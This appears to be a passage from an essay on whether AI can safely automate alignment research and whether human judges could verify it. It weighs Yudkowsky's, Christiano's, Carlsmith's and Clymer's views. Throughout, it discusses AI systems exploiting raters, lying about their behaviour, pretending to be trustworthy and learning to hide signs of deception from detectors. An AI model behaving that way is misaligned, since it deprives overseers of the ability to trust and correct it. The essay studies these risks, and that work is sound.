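AI companies hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Someone would have to judge whether that research is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks disputes between human researchers show why this plan would fail.

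Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, have argued for years about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky says that onlookers, including those who fund the research, cannot tell which of them is right. If they cannot judge between two people, he argues, they cannot judge an AI system's proposals either. Training could make this worse, because a system rewarded for proposals that convince human raters will learn what convinces them, including arguments that exploit their mistakes.

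Yudkowsky illustrates this with Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the 2023 study. He imagines that in 2020 it had wanted an AI system that would tell it if its own forecasts about AI were groundless. If the foundation's judges always gave prizes to reassuring essays, a system trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

Christiano holds that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. This is often true because people can try the solution and see whether it works. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can safely do this with a plan for controlling an AI system much cleverer than people, since a failure could kill them. Experiments on weaker systems help only if stronger ones behave in the same way, and an untrustworthy AI could lie about whether they do. He does not think a mathematical proof would help much either, because someone would first have to state precisely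 what it means for such a system to be safe, and he considers this nearly the whole problem.

Yudkowsky generalises too quickly from one dispute to all alignment research. He and Christiano disagree largely about what future systems will be like, which nobody can yet observe. Other research is easier to judge, and Yudkowsky accepts that people can often tell whether someone has worked out what is happening inside a neural network. A funder who cannot tell which researcher is right overall may still recognise a particular mistake when someone points it out. But she cannot confirm in the same way that no mistakes remain, which she would need to know before releasing a dangerous system.

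### Starting with work that people can check

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research. Empirical research includes running experiments on AI systems and building tools to monitor them, and other people can repeat the experiments and see whether the tools work. Conceptual research includes arguments about the behavior of AI systems much more capable than today's, which people have to judge more as they judge philosophy.

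Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the system that produced it. People who cannot assess an argument directly may still be able to study how the system behaves on problems with known answers, or look for signs of deception in its reasoning. He suggests automating empirical research first, then using the results to make AI systems trustworthy enough for conceptual work.

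Some evidence for the first step already exists. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced common failures, such as deception and flattery, without making the trained model less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. But the company already knew how to score these failures, and it was assessing its own systems.

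It is much less clear whether the second step would work, because people would have to trust a system on conceptual questions after checking it mainly on empirical ones. Users of AlphaFold face a similar problem with proteins unlike those it has been tested on, but they can usually check its predictions by experiment. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can measure progress in AI's abilities objectively, for instance by revenue, and can try again after a failure. For alignment, they ultimately depend on human judgement and may not get another chance.

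*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if the AI researchers are honest. Many alignment tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear standard of success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot measure alignment itself, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, and may misjudge what the results show.

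Combining the results could also make the overall verdict far too confident, even if each result is correct. Suppose that each of five tests would miss a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five would miss it only once in 3,125 times. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, all five could miss it 20 per cent of the time.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has suggested making AI systems more capable in small steps, starting with one that can do what a trusted researcher could do in three months. Many copies of it would then build and check a system capable of six months' work, and so on. Human judges would only have to make sure that the early systems were not pretending to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky compared this to a chain of people, each slightly cleverer than the last, in which the least clever person is supposed to control the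 cleverest.

Other critics asked what developers should do when they catch a system pretending. If they train it to stop, they may only teach it to hide the signs. One proposal is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide which training methods to abandon. How well this works depends on how often training produces deceptive systems. Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of deceptive systems and never flags an honest one. If half of all training methods produce deceptive systems, about 9 per cent of the systems that pass will be deceptive. If 99 per cent of methods do, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on how good the detector is and still disagree about whether to trust a system that passes.

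### Why the disagreements last

Experts may keep disagreeing because the question is hard, there is little evidence, or they weigh the same evidence from different starting points.

The two camps in the consciousness dispute accept the same measurements, taken with three methods from more than 200 people, but disagree about what their theories implied, so lack of data is not the main problem. Their prior commitments surely affect how they read the results. But a newcomer without such commitments would face the same difficulty, because nobody knows how to derive a definite prediction about the brain from a general claim about phi or broadcasting. The Cogitate study therefore mainly supports the view that the question is hard. An outsider who cannot follow either theory can still learn from the study that each camp was wrong about something it had agreed to test.

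Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and doubted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Participants in both groups also said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers did. This may be reasonable if the peers have learned something new, but it makes agreement within a group weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, as Goldman warned.

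When two groups start so far apart, even evidence they interpret the same way can widen the gap. Suppose both agree that some piece of evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent should rise to about 1.2 per cent, and a worried person at 20 per cent should rise to about 71 per cent. The gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to 70, though neither person had made a mistake. Enough evidence would eventually bring them together, so the disagreement lasts partly because there is so little evidence.

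Yudkowsky and Christiano's dispute remains unsettled mainly for lack of evidence, since nobody has yet built the kind of system they disagree about. Onlookers' failure to pick a winner is therefore weak evidence of how well people could judge an AI system's experiments. It is more worrying for conceptual research, because an AI system that argued about future systems would be just as short of evidence to show its judges. A funder who cannot settle such an argument can still refuse to rely on it, just as mathematicians can treat the abc conjecture as unproved without deciding who is right about Mochizuki's theory. But mathematicians can wait indefinitely, and an AI company may feel that it cannot if it expects its competitors to go ahead.
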